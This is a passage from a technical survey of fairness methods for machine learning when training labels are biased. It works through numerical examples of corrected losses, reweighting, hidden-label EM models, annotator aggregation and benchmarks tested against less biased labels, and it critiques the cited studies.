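| Wrong labels, no correction | 8.4 / 76.1 | 12.9 / 53.7 | 2.7 / 70.5 |
| Corrected loss, known rates | 1.5 / 81.2 | 0.9 / 65.7 | 11.8 / 68.5 |
| Corrected loss, estimated rates | 1.4 / 76.0 | 2.5 / 58.8 | 11.1 / 71.5 |
| Peer loss, known rates | 1.2 / 77.0 | 1.4 / 60.3 | 0.0 / 70.0 |
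| Peer loss, estimated rates | 1.7 / 75.1 | 1.4 / 57.6 | 1.6 / 70.5 |

With known rates, the corrected loss regained most of the lost accuracy on the census data and nearly all of it on the arrest data. The other results are less impressive than the small gaps between groups suggest. About three-quarters of people in the census data earn at most $50,000, and about 70% of borrowers in the German data are good risks, so predicting the same outcome for everyone would score about 76% and 70%, with no gap between groups. The peer loss's accuracy is close to those figures on both datasets. The experiments also never test the corrected loss without the corrected constraints, so we can't tell how much harm the faulty constraints did.

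The accuracy gain on the census data disappeared when the rates were estimated. Wang and colleagues estimate them with confident learning, which trains an ordinary model on the observed labels. It then counts a person as truly positive if the model's predicted probability of a positive label is at least the average probability it predicts for people recorded as positive. It uses a matching rule to count people as truly negative.

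In the worked population, this rule counts all of B's strong files as true positives and all its weak files as true negatives. The resulting estimate is that 60% of B's positives and 10% of its negatives have the wrong label. If the groups are equal, the real figures are 50% and 0%, but the corrected learner still makes the right decisions. If B's labels are correct, the estimates are the same but the learner's decisions are wrong.

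Wang and colleagues prove that small errors in the estimated rates increase the risk only slightly, and they rely on large samples to make those errors small. But large samples help only if the estimator converges to the true rates, and here it doesn't.

They also tested the methods on data without added errors. On the census data, the corrected loss lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 77.0% and widened the gap between groups from 0.5 to 3.5 points. On the arrest data, it narrowed the gap from 4.5 to 2.9 points but lowered accuracy by about two points. The researchers suggest that the arrest labels may contain more human bias. That inference is weak, because they measured the gap on test labels from the same records. If the census labels are close to the truth, the census result shows the harm done by correcting errors that aren't there, which Wang and colleagues themselves warn about.

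### Assuming that the true labels are fair

*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* assumes that the unbiased labelling behind the data satisfies the developer's fairness criterion. It uses this assumption in place of the flip rates.

With demographic parity as the criterion, the assumption is that the average true score is the same in both groups, so their base rates are equal. The method represents the labeller's attempt to be accurate by assuming that the observed scores are as close as possible to the true ones, given how far they depart from parity. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a file with true score s and observed score o, it is

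o log(o / s) + (1 − o) log((1 − o) / (1 − s))

Minimising the average of this quantity, for a fixed departure from parity, means adding a multiple λ of the parity constraint and setting the derivative to zero:

log(o / (1 − o)) = log(s / (1 − s)) − λc

The constraint's coefficient, c, depends only on the group, so the observed odds of a positive label, o / (1 − o), are the true odds multiplied by the same factor for everyone in a group. To undo the bias, the developer multiplies the observed odds by the inverse factor, k. This can be done by giving each recorded positive a weight of k / (1 + k) and each recorded negative a weight of 1 / (1 + k). The ratio of weighted positives to weighted negatives then equals the true odds.

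Nobody knows k in advance, so the algorithm searches for it:

1. Train a classifier with equal weights.
2. Compare each protected group's average prediction with the average for the whole population.
3. Raise k for groups whose average is too low, and lower it for groups whose average is too high.
4. Recompute the weights, retrain and repeat.

The experiments used 100 rounds. The method works with any training software that accepts weights. It never alters a recorded label, which the researchers consider an advantage because changing labels could count as training on falsified data.

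If the developer lists only B as protected in the worked example, the search ends at k = 3.67, where B's average prediction reaches 50%.

| | Observed score | Corrected score | True score, equal groups | True score, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, strong file | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| B, weak file | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

If the groups are equal, the corrected scores lead to the right decisions but are not the true scores, because random flips don't multiply the odds by a constant. Here they divide the odds by 6 for strong files and by 2.25 for weak ones. In the example with evenly spread scores, this mismatch puts B's cut at about 0.43 instead of 0.50. The error is much larger if B's labels are correct, because the method still raises B's average to 50%. It relies on the "we're all equal" assumption, so it treats any difference between the groups as bias.

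Equal opportunity is defined on the true labels, which are unknown, so the algorithm checks it on the observed labels instead. It does the same for equalized odds and also searches for separate factors for positives and negatives.

The paper also proves that, if λ has the right value and the scores vary smoothly with the features, the learned scores approach the true ones as the amount of data grows. The guaranteed rate is very slow. With ten features, halving the bound on the error takes about 17 million times as much data, unless the data vary in fewer than ten dimensions. The theorem also assumes the right λ and doesn't show that the algorithm finds it.

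In the main experiments, on five standard datasets and four fairness criteria, the method had the smallest fairness violation in 15 of 20 comparisons, but its error rate was higher than that of unconstrained training in all 20. On data about crime rates in American communities, enforcing demographic parity raised the error rate from 11.6% to 30.1%. The researchers measured both figures on recorded labels, so the increase could reflect either a true loss of accuracy or a successful correction for label bias.

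A further experiment did use true labels. The researchers took MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and changed 20% of the training labels to "2". They then required the classifier to predict "2" for 10% of images, the correct share.

| Training | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|
| True labels | 97.9% |
| Biased labels, no constraint | 88.2% |
| Biased labels, adjusting predictions afterwards | 89.8% |
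| Biased labels, ordinary constrained training | 94.1% |
| Biased labels, reweighting | 96.2% |

Reweighting regained about four-fifths of the lost accuracy, although these errors don't multiply the odds by a constant either. The constraint alone regained about three-fifths. Both methods needed to be given the correct share of "2"s. A lender correcting group B's labels would need B's true base rate, but has no source for it. Digits are also easy to tell apart, so nearly every true score is close to 0 or 1 and a rough correction is enough.

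### Preparing for the worst case

*Fair Learning with Biased Labels* addresses uncertainty about the errors more directly. Heng-Chien Liou presented the work as a poster in July 2026, at a symposium held alongside the machine-learning conference ICML. Liou assumes that people come from an ideal, unbiased distribution, and that errors then corrupt their labels at rates that depend on their group. The learner looks for the classifier with the best worst-case performance over the unbiased distributions that could have produced the data, rather than settling on one set of error rates. Liou shows that this is equivalent to minimising the observed risk minus a correction with an explicit formula. The resulting algorithms need only the biased data.

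Worst-case reasoning of this general kind can be applied to the worked population, where the records fit any flip rate from 0 to 0.6. Accepting B's 50 strong files matches 20 true labels if the rate is 0 and all 50 if it is 0.6. Rejecting them matches 30 and none, respectively. A learner that maximises its worst case therefore accepts them, since 20 matches are better than none. But if the developer considers only rates up to 0.3, the worst case for rejecting rises to 21, and the learner rejects them. A worst-case method doesn't require knowing the flip rate, but its result can still depend on which rates the developer treats as possible.

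In experiments on partly synthetic data, Liou's methods were both more accurate and fairer on the unbiased distribution than unconstrained training. This is encouraging but not decisive, since ordinary equal opportunity also beats unconstrained training in the worked example's population.

### Equal calibration on the true labels

Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025), in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, consider models that output a probability instead of a decision. Their criterion, group sufficiency, requires that a given prediction mean the same thing in both groups:

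P(Y = 1 | prediction, A) = P(Y = 1 | prediction, B)

Sufficiency is slightly weaker than calibration, because a prediction of 0.7 could correspond to 60% positives if it does so in both groups. Applying the same conversion to everyone's predictions would then make the model calibrated. When base rates differ, sufficiency generally conflicts with equalized odds, so this method and those of Wang and colleagues have different aims.

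Suppose a model predicts 0.4 for 100 people in A and 100 in B, and 40 in each group have positive labels. The model satisfies sufficiency on the observed labels. But if A's labels are correct and half of the truly positive people in B have negative labels, 40 people in A and 80 in B are truly positive. The overall share is 60%, and each group differs from it by 20 points. Zhang and colleagues call this difference, averaged over predictions and groups, the sufficiency gap. They prove that sufficiency on the observed labels carries over to the true labels if both groups have the same flip rates. Unlike the similar claim about equalized odds, this result doesn't require equal base rates.

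The paper's formula for the size of the gap is less reliable. It converts the observed share of positives in the whole population into a true share using the average of the groups' flip rates, which is 0.25 here. This gives 0.4 / 0.75 = 53%, but the actual share is 60%. The average is too low because B has more of the true positives, so a third of all positives have negative labels. One of the paper's two methods, SUF-REG, minimises this formula directly.

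The other method, CMI-REG, avoids the problem by using each person's own group rates. It penalises conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing a person's group helps predict their true label when the model's prediction is already known. If this information is zero, the sufficiency gap is zero too, and for a yes-or-no label the gap is never more than the square root of half the information. In the example the information is 0.086, so the bound is 0.208, just above the actual gap of 0.200.

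In each training step, the method first fits two small models to the main model's output. One predicts the true label from that output alone, and the other also uses the person's group. Both have the known flip rates built in. The method then measures the difference in how well they predict, correcting for wrong labels in the same way as the loss described earlier. Finally, it adjusts the main model to reduce the ordinary loss plus a multiple of that difference. After training, the main model doesn't need a person's group.

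In the example, the first small model would estimate the overall share at 50% instead of the true 60%, because it fits a single share to groups whose shares differ. Even so, with accurate flip rates and enough data, the penalty disappears only when the groups have the same share.

Zhang and colleagues added their penalties to seven existing losses and tested them on eight datasets, four with artificial errors in one group's labels and four with natural errors. The table shows some results for CMI-REG. Ranking accuracy is the chance that the model ranks a random positive above a random negative, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

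| Dataset and base loss | Errors | Ranking accuracy, without and with the penalty | Sufficiency gap, without and with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, ordinary loss | Artificial | 0.899, 0.903 | 0.029, 0.016 |
| Passing the bar exam, noise-robust loss | Artificial | 0.462, 0.257 | 0.099, 0.050 |
| Passing a school exam, noise-robust loss | Natural | 0.683, 0.681 | 0.073, 0.048 |
| Toxic online comments, ordinary loss | Natural | 0.929, 0.929 | 0.004, 0.005 |

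The first row is a clear improvement. In the second, the gap is the smallest of any method on that dataset under this type of error, but the model ranks people worse than chance. A small sufficiency gap doesn't show that predictions are useful, since a model that predicts the same value for everyone has no gap if base rates are equal. On the comments dataset and two image datasets, the gap was negligible before any correction. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that those datasets have little label bias, which would make them a weak test of a method for removing it.

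The largest improvement was on the census data, where the gap fell from 0.100 to 0.028, matching the 7.2-point reduction in the paper's summary. The setting was extreme, as 75% of women's labels were wrong. Flip rates that sum to 1.5 reverse the ranking, so the women most likely to have a high income were the least likely to be labelled as having one. A developer can undo this reversal if they know the flip rates, but not if they assume that most labels are right.

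In similar tests, one version of CMI-REG did about as well with estimated rates as with known ones when 60% of women's labels were wrong. When 80% were wrong, using estimated rates instead of known ones lowered its ranking accuracy from 0.892 to 0.569 and raised the gap from 0.021 to 0.082.

The best results also relied on correct labels because the researchers used a set of them to choose each model's settings. On the census data with errors in one direction, CMI-REG reduced the average gap across the seven losses from 0.026 to 0.023 when they chose settings this way, but only to 0.025 when they used biased labels instead. A developer who has some correct labels may gain more by using them to estimate the flip rates than by using them to tune the penalty.

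## Treating the true label as a hidden variable

The corrected losses in the previous section take the flip rates as given, whereas a hidden-variable model estimates them together with the true labels. It treats each person's true label as missing data, and models both how true labels relate to features and how they turned into the recorded labels.

### One model for people and records

Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck (2020), in *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions*, use this form:

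P(features, group, Y, Ỹ) = P(group) × P(Y) × P(features | Y, group) × P(Ỹ | Y, group)

The fairness assumption is that the factor P(Y) doesn't depend on group, so the hidden label has the same base rate in both groups. The last factor lets the flip rates differ by group. After fitting the model to the records, the developer bases decisions on P(Y = 1 | features, group) and ignores the predicted record. This probability has the same average in both groups, which is a form of demographic parity, but applying a yes-or-no cutoff can still produce different acceptance rates.

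The last factor also leaves out the features, so within a group the chance of a label error depends only on the true label. Choi and colleagues show why the model needs this restriction. If the recorded label could also depend directly on the features, the model could reproduce any dataset even when its hidden label was unrelated to everything else.

Even with this restriction, the records don't determine a single answer. With K kinds of file in each group, the records give 4K − 2 independent proportions, but the model has 4K + 1 unknowns. In the first worked population, any shared base rate from 37.5% to 62.5% fits the records perfectly. Swapping "positive" and "negative" throughout the hidden labels also leaves the fit unchanged, but reverses every decision. Leaving aside these swapped versions, every solution accepts the strong files in both groups, but the number of wrong labels varies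 between solutions. Further assumptions, such as that group A's labels are correct, are needed to narrow these to one solution.

### One round of expectation-maximisation

Expectation-maximisation (EM) is the standard way to fit a model when some of the data are missing. The E-step uses the current estimates to calculate each person's chance of being truly positive. The M-step then re-estimates the model, treating those chances as counts. The two steps alternate until the estimates stop changing much.

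Suppose that A's labels are correct and that B's only errors are positives recorded as negative. The first guess is a base rate of 50% in both groups and a flip rate of 0.25 in B. It also takes the proportions among B's recorded labels at face value, so 80% of positives and 40% of negatives have strong files. For someone in B with a strong file and a negative label, the chance of being truly positive is

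(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.1 / 0.3 = 1/3

| Group B | People | Chance of being truly positive | Expected positives, first round | Expected positives at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong file, recorded positive | 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Strong file, recorded negative | 30 | 0.33 | 10 | 20 |
| Weak file, recorded positive | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Weak file, recorded negative | 45 | 0.08 | 3.5 | 5 |
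| Total | 100 | | 38.5 | 50 |

In the M-step, 13.5 of B's 38.5 expected positives have negative labels, so the new flip rate is 0.35. The shared base rate becomes (150 + 38.5)/400, or 47%. The next two rounds raise the flip rate to 0.40 and 0.44. The flip rate eventually reaches 0.5 and the base rate returns to 50%, which matches the equal-groups explanation of the data.

EM's starting point matters because a poor one can lead to the reversed solution. Choi and colleagues start by assuming that every hidden label equals the recorded one. Taken literally, this assumption sets the flip rates to exactly zero, and EM could never move away from it because a zero flip rate rules out hidden positives in every later round. The starting rates therefore have to be slightly above zero.

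### Latent fair decisions

Choi and colleagues represent the joint distribution with a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that can describe complicated relations between features and still give exact probabilities quickly. The model needs to fit the data closely because a poor fit can hide unfairness. In their small example, a classifier's average prediction is 0.65 for one group and 0.52 for the other. Under a model that wrongly assumes the feature has the same distribution in both groups, both averages are 0.55 and the classifier appears fair.

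The researchers tested the method on synthetic data with 10 to 30 features. Half of each group was truly positive. In the majority group, 90% of the truly positive cases and 40% of the truly negative cases were labelled positive. In the minority group, the figures were 80% and 10%. The method's accuracy on the true labels was about 17 percentage points higher than that of a logistic regression trained under a fairness constraint. But the researchers drew these data from a circuit with equal base rates, so the result shows that the method works when its assumptions are true.

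*A Probabilistic Approach to Fairness under Label Bias* (Anchlia and Choi, 2023) used the same model to clean data for other methods. The model estimates the probability that each person's true label is positive, taking the recorded label into account. The developer can replace the recorded labels with labels inferred from these probabilities, or keep the records and use the probabilities as weights.

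On synthetic data with ten features, this greatly improved both audits and training. One classifier had a true gap of 19.7 points between the groups' true positive rates. The gap was 4.1 points when measured with the recorded labels and 17.4 when measured with labels sampled from the model. Logistic regression predicted 60.6% of true labels correctly after training on the recorded labels, 72.0% after training on the cleaned labels and 72.1% after training on the true labels.

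The evidence from real data is much weaker. Anchlia and Choi report that the inferred labels are 98% accurate on COMPAS and 97% accurate on the census income data, and conclude that developers can rely on them. But these figures measure agreement with the recorded labels, which the method assumes are unreliable, so a method that changed no labels would score 100%.

*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) takes a related approach in which the developer writes the recording process as rules in a probabilistic programming language. Under one template, a recorded label is positive if the true label is positive and no negative bias changed it, or if the true label is negative and a positive bias changed it. Other templates cover biased features. Writing out the rules makes the assumptions easier to dispute, but it does not make them easier to verify.

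### Choosing the base rate

*Tuning Fairness by Balancing Target Labels* (Kehrenberg, Chen and Quadrianto, 2018) lets the developer choose the hidden base rate, τ. If a group's recorded rate, ρ, is below τ, the method keeps every recorded positive and assumes that a share (τ − ρ)/(1 − ρ) of the recorded negatives should be positive too. For group B in the worked population, with τ = 50% and ρ = 25%, this is a third of the 75 recorded negatives, or 25 people.

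The method doesn't pick out those 25. It trains a classifier for the hidden label, converts its output into a probability for the recorded label, and compares that with the data:

P(recorded positive | features, B) = (ρ / τ) × P(hidden positive | features)

Choosing τ is therefore the same as choosing a flip rate of 1 − ρ/τ, here 0.5. If a group's recorded rate is above τ, the method assumes instead that some of its negatives were recorded as positive. With τ = 37.5%, halfway between the two recorded rates, it would assume that a third of B's positives were recorded as negative and a fifth of A's negatives were recorded as positive. The experiments mostly used this halfway rate.

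On the census data, an ordinary logistic regression gave women positive predictions at 52% of the rate for men. The new method raised this to 93%, while accuracy fell from 89.8% to 88.6%. An older method that reweights the data reached 96% with an accuracy of 90.0%, so treating the true label as hidden had no clear advantage here.

Before measuring these figures, the researchers removed people from the test set until there were equal numbers of women and men among both the high earners and the low earners. They argue that a test set with unequal rates has the same defect as the training set. This is consistent with their assumption, but they therefore measured accuracy on a population they had built to satisfy that assumption.

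### Several measures of the same thing

A measurement model doesn't require equal base rates, because it uses several imperfect indicators of the same hidden quantity. Its central assumption is that these indicators are related only through that quantity. For example, if a patient's true health were known, a high blood-pressure reading would not help predict the patient's medical costs.

*Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to the health-care data from Obermeyer and colleagues. The model has eight indicators of health, including costs, the number of active chronic conditions, blood pressure and measures of diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure. The previous year's data predict health, and health predicts the indicators, with all relations linear. The researchers let race affect health when fitting the model, but give every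 patient the same value for race when scoring.

They first built a cost-based score that ranked patients much as the commercial algorithm had, with a rank correlation of 0.82. At the same score, Black patients had more chronic conditions than White patients. Correcting the score for race narrowed this difference only slightly. When they predicted hidden health instead, the difference largely disappeared.

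Part of that improvement comes from the design of the check. The number of chronic conditions is one of the eight indicators, so a score that predicts all eight should do better on it than a score that predicts costs alone. A stronger test would have left one indicator out of the model and compared patients on that indicator.

The model also estimates how each indicator differs between equally healthy Black and White patients. Costs were 21.9% higher for White patients (95% interval 18.7% to 25.2%). The number of chronic conditions also differed, so it isn't a neutral measure either. The paper's table and text give opposite directions for these differences, but for costs the text matches the finding of Obermeyer and colleagues that less money went to Black patients. Allowing for the differences did not make the risk scores fairer.

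An indicator's errors can also depend on the decision, since a treatment changes the outcome that doctors later record. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, 2023) corrects for wrong labels, treatment effects and selection together. The correction requires the error rates, and the paper includes a method for estimating them when they are unknown.

### People without a label

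Hidden-label models can also learn from people whose outcomes nobody observed. In *Don't Throw It Away!*, Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) consider a university that sees grades only for the students it admits and believes that grades understate one group's potential. They assume that potential has the same distribution in every group.

The method uses a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. One network compresses each applicant's record into a few numbers, and the other is trained to rebuild the record from those numbers and the applicant's group. Because the second network receives the group separately, the compressed numbers don't have to include it. Refused applicants have no grades, but their features still help to train both networks. The university's gain from a refusal is always zero. The university then decides from the compressed numbers, using an exploring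 policy so that it keeps seeing new labels.

The researchers compared this with the exploring policies of Kilbertus and colleagues on three real datasets, starting from a harsh policy that labelled only 10–18% of people. Each cell shows the average utility per applicant over 200 rounds, multiplied by 100, followed by the gap in acceptance rates in percentage points.

| Method | COMPAS | German credit | Medical spending survey |
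|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, labelled and unlabelled people | 6.2 / 10.4 | 20.3 / 8.2 | 8.0 / 10.1 |
| Labelled people only, fairness penalty | 3.6 / 10.8 | 19.4 / 10.2 | 6.8 / 11.0 |
| Labelled people only, no penalty | 4.6 / 14.6 | 20.4 / 10.8 | 7.6 / 19.1 |

Including data from unlabelled people clearly helped, particularly on the COMPAS data. But the utilities were calculated from recorded labels, so they don't measure how well the method identified true potential. On synthetic data, where the researchers knew the true labels, the unconstrained policy had higher utility than the fair one when measured with the recorded labels, but about the same utility when measured with the true labels.

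The paper's theory is less specific than its goal. It proves that the compressed numbers capture the information in the true label plus the information in the noise, minus an approximation error, but it doesn't separate the label from the noise. The numbers represent whatever in an applicant's record is unrelated to group, which could include luck or taste as well as potential. If potential did differ between the groups, the method would remove that difference along with the bias. Rateike and colleagues advise users to check whether they can reasonably assume equal potential in their case.

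Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, make a weaker assumption. They study hospital records in which an untested patient counts as healthy. Doctors test women too rarely for heart disease, for example, so more of women's illness goes unrecorded. Chang and Wiens allow the groups to have different base rates but assume that, among patients with the same features, group affects who gets tested and not who is ill. They also need a record of who was tested.

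Their algorithm is a version of EM that starts from a model trained on tested patients. In the E-step, each tested patient keeps the test result as a label, and each untested patient gets a pseudo-label, which is the model's current estimate of the probability of illness. The M-step retrains the model on these labels and penalises high estimates for untested patients whom doctors would probably have tested. The penalty lowers estimates most where testing is common, to offset the advantage of the group that doctors test more.

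The result is useful for ranking patients but not for deciding whether an illness is more likely than not, because the training objective counts ill patients twice if they were tested. Suppose that 40% of the patients with a certain file are ill and that doctors test a random half of them. If the model can fit that file separately, it learns a score of about 0.51, which is above a cutoff of 1/2 even though only 40% are ill.

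In a simulation, doctors tested a quarter of all patients and were twice as likely to test patients from the group with half the illness rate. The new method's ranking accuracy was 0.787, compared with 0.657 for a model trained on the recorded labels. A model trained only on tested patients reached 0.815, but its ranking quality could differ more between the groups. The area between the groups' curves of true against false positive rates was as large as 0.083 for that model, compared with 0.060 for the new method.

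Chang and Wiens also used records of 5,301 hospital patients to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Doctors had tested about 90% of them, so the researchers treated the labels as true and then hid many of them by simulating biased testing rules. Ranking accuracy was 0.620 with their method, 0.593 with the next best method and 0.633 with all the labels. Their method came close to the result with all the labels, but even that result was not far above guessing.

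Valdrighi and colleagues distinguish between labels that already exist but are hidden and labels that exist only after acceptance. An untested patient is either ill or not, and a later test might show which. A refused borrower never had a loan to repay, so a pseudo-label for that person is a prediction about something that didn't happen, and no later check of the same person can show what the label should have been.

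### Combining many annotators

When labels depend on human judgement, a developer can ask several people to label each case and treat their answers as imperfect evidence of a hidden true label. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, study how this affects the gap between groups. In their model, each annotator's probability of being right may depend on the group and features of the case.

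They prove that, with enough good annotators, the gap in the combined labels quickly approaches the gap in the true labels. But combining labels from only a few annotators can widen the gap. Suppose every case in both groups is truly positive, annotators judge independently, and each is right 90% of the time about group A. The table shows how often a majority vote gives a positive label.

| Annotators | Group A | Group B, if each is right 60% of the time | Group B, if each is right 40% of the time |
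|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 97% | 65% | 35% |
| 101 | 100% | 98% | 2% |

If annotators are usually right about B, using three of them widens the gap slightly, and using 101 almost closes it. If they are usually wrong about B, adding more of them makes the gap nearly total. The theorem's condition for majority voting is hard to meet when some annotators may be wrong every time. If the good annotators are right at least 60% of the time, they must make up more than 83% of the crowd.

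A Bayesian vote, which weights annotators by their skill, can do better because it reverses the answers of those who are usually wrong. Measuring skill directly requires true labels, but an EM method from 1979 estimates it from the annotators' answers alone.

Unlike Choi and colleagues, Singer and colleagues infer the true label and enforce equality in separate steps. Their algorithm, FairCrowd, takes the combined probabilities, then raises the cutoff for one group and lowers it for the other just enough to bring the acceptance gap within a chosen limit. The smaller group's cutoff moves further. In tests on judgements of COMPAS defendants and on online comments, FairCrowd generally predicted better than an existing method that flips labels after aggregation, especially under strict limits. Enforcing equality usually made the predictions worse, but it made little difference for majority votes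 on the COMPAS cases.

### When the model returns the equality it assumed

The models of Choi et al., Kehrenberg et al. and Rateike et al. all assume equal base rates, so fitting one is not evidence that the groups' base rates are equal. In the worked population, EM would infer the same 25 hidden positives in group B even if every label were correct.

A close fit to the data doesn't answer this objection, because a model with correct labels and unequal base rates fits the worked population exactly as well as the hidden-label model does. Choi and colleagues prove that their hidden-label model fits at least as well as one in which the recorded label is independent of group, and strictly better if the recorded rates differ. But the records are plainly inconsistent with that independent-label model, so fitting better than it doesn't answer the objection either.

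The records can rule out equal base rates only in unusual cases. Suppose that 40% of B had strong files and that nobody in B with a weak file had a positive label. If the only errors are missed positives, and true positives are missed at the same rate in strong and weak files, then at most 40% of B can be truly positive, so a shared base rate of 50% is impossible.

Using several indicators helps substantially because it lets the data show a difference in health between the groups. But at least one indicator must work equally well for both groups. If all eight health measures understated Black patients' illness to the same degree, the model would estimate that Black patients were healthier, and adding a ninth measure with the same fault wouldn't help. This is a serious limitation in criminal justice, where arrests, charges and convictions all begin with the police.

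A held-out audit, where one is possible, can test the assumption. Suppose an auditor checks ten of B's 30 people with strong files and negative labels and finds that six are truly positive, while the fitted model predicts about seven. The truly positive share of all such people could still be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, but that whole range is above the break-even level of one in six. The developer can also enter the audited labels as known values in the E-step, as Chang and Wiens do with test results. If A's labels are taken as correct and B's errors all go in one direction, the audit can then determine B's flip rate without assuming equal base rates.

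Where an audit is impossible, a developer can calculate how far apart the groups' base rates would have to be to change the decision. In the worked population, the true score of B's strong files is 1.6 times B's base rate, whatever the flip rate, so accepting them is right as long as B's base rate is above 31.25%, which is 18.75 points below A's. A lender who doubts that the base rates are equal, but is confident that they differ by less than 15 points, can make the same decision as one who assumes equality. That confidence has to come from evidence outside the records. If B's observed scores were 0.3 and 0.2 instead of 0.4 and 0.1, the margin would be smaller, and a difference of just over 8 points would reverse the decision.

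## What tests against less biased labels show

Researchers usually test a fairness method on held-out cases from the same records they used to train it. Those cases have the same kinds of label errors as the training data, and with enough data, a fairness constraint can't raise accuracy measured against such labels. Measured accuracy can therefore fall under the constraint whether or not the critique is right.

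A real test needs two labels for each person, a biased one for training and a less biased one for testing. Few datasets have both, so researchers have simulated people, altered the labels in existing datasets, or asked volunteers to judge cases whose outcomes were already known.

### Simulated people and altered arrest records

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) used two kinds of data in *Unlocking Fairness*. For the first, they simulated people whose features and true labels were unrelated to their group, then generated biased labels from the true ones. A setting, β, controlled how often bias altered a label. For the second, they treated the recorded reoffending labels in the COMPAS data as correct and generated biased labels from those. Because the recorded reoffending rates differ between groups in COMPAS, they also made a version of the test data with cases removed until the rates were equal.

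They proposed a classifier that learns partly from people without labels. Training minimises

loss on labelled people + η × (average prediction for A − average prediction for B)²

where a prediction is a probability between 0 and 1, the averages cover the unlabelled people, and η sets the weight of the penalty. In the first worked population, a model that had learned the biased scores would predict 0.5 on average for A and 0.25 for B, so the squared difference would be 0.0625. The penalty is a soft form of demographic parity and, like that criterion, doesn't use labels.

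The experiments compared six systems:

- logistic regression trained on the biased labels
- logistic regression trained on the unbiased labels, as an ideal
- random guessing in proportion to the biased labels
- logistic regression with the same penalty, computed on the training data
- logistic regression on training data reweighted for fairness
- the new method, with the penalty computed on unlabelled people

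Wick and colleagues measured fairness as the ratio of the groups' acceptance rates, where 1 is perfect. They measured accuracy with a weighted F1 score. F1 combines the share of positives a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right, and the weighted score averages F1 over both labels. Each result is a mean over ten generated datasets or, for COMPAS, ten random splits.

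Wick and colleagues trained classifiers with increasingly strong fairness penalties on the COMPAS data, with equal rates and β = 0.25. The fairer classifiers scored worse against the biased labels and better against the unbiased ones. The effect was modest. The F1 scores plotted on their conference poster range from about 0.59 to 0.65 on the biased labels and from about 0.58 to 0.64 on the unbiased ones. When they varied β in further experiments, the fair classifiers' advantage on the unbiased labels grew as label bias increased.

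Wick and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem circular, since they assume that the truth is fair and then find that fair classifiers are closer to it. They answer that fairness doesn't guarantee accuracy, because random guessing is fair too. They are right, as the earlier population in which a constrained learner rejects everyone also shows. But the simulation builds in equal base rates, the condition that most favours demographic parity. It shows that the predicted gain appears with ordinary software and limited data, not that courts or banks would see it.

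On the COMPAS data with unequal rates, enforcing fairness lowered accuracy on the unbiased labels when label bias was low and raised it only once the bias was large. A variation on the worked population shows how this can happen. Suppose only 30 of B's 100 people have strong files, while A stays the same. Under demographic parity, the learner accepts A's 150 strong files and, to match that rate, B's 30 strong files and 20 of its weak ones. Its true accuracy is 77% whatever the flip rate. Without the constraint, true accuracy is 80% while the flip rate is below 0.375. Above that point, the learner rejects everyone in B, and true accuracy drops to 75.5%. The constraint therefore lowers true accuracy by 3 points below the threshold and raises it by 1.5 points above it.

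A method that models the label errors can avoid the initial loss if it uses the right error rate. In simulations where the groups truly differed, *ProbLog4Fairness* came close to the true difference in acceptance rates, while the methods that enforced parity wrongly removed it. The simulated bias rate was 0.3, and assuming a slightly different rate did little harm.

### Training data that leave people out

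Wick and colleagues also tested selection bias, keeping label bias at 20%. They made positive examples from the protected group increasingly rare in the training data, but left the test data and the unlabelled people representative.

The unconstrained classifier became unfair to the protected group. The two methods that enforced fairness on the training data overcorrected, becoming unfair to the other group and less accurate. The same thing happens in the worked population when half of B's positives are missing and the learner accepts a sixth of B's weak files to satisfy demographic parity. On the full population, that rule accepts 58% of B and 50% of A.

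The penalty on unlabelled people kept the ratio of acceptance rates close to 1 at every level of selection bias. It also gave higher accuracy than the unconstrained classifier, even on test labels with 20% bias. This is possible because the training and test data came from different populations, so the unconstrained classifier was no longer the best match for the test labels. A bank could do the same with the files of applicants it refused, but those files would not represent people who never applied.

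### Students with two labels

Lenders and Calders (2022) argue in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* that simulated bias is unlikely to mirror the complicated ways in which real people are biased. To avoid this problem, they started from a public dataset about high-school students that records their habits and whether they passed an exam. They then asked volunteers to predict the students' grades from short profiles, and expected the volunteers to underrate boys.

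*Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) describes how each volunteer ranked eight students and predicted their grades. Some volunteers first saw material suggesting that boys do worse at school, because a pilot study had found that this could trigger bias. In the version of the data that Lenders used for testing, each volunteer's two lowest-ranked students get the label "fail" and the two highest get "pass". The other four apparently keep their exam results, so about half of the biased labels are correct by design.

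| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 428 | 428 |
| Passed the exam | 361 | 346 |
| Passed, but labelled "fail" | 54 (15% of passes) | 105 (30% of passes) |
| Failed, but labelled "pass" | 17 (25% of fails) | 7 (9% of fails) |

Both kinds of error favour girls. The errors also depend on the features, although most of the theory in earlier sections assumes they don't. Of the 272 students with less than two hours of study time, 94 (35%) passed but have the label "fail", compared with 19% of all students. Most of the 272 are boys, so a stereotype about lazy students also hurts boys as a group.

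Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, compared ten fairness methods on data about these students. They trained each method on the volunteers' predictions, tested it against both the predictions and the exam results, and averaged the scores over five random splits. Accuracy fell as fairness rose when they tested against the predictions, which is the usual trade-off, but it rose with fairness when they tested against the exam results. The methods with the best trade-off on the predictions did worse on the exam results, so a developer who chose a method by its score on the biased labels would tend to choose badly.

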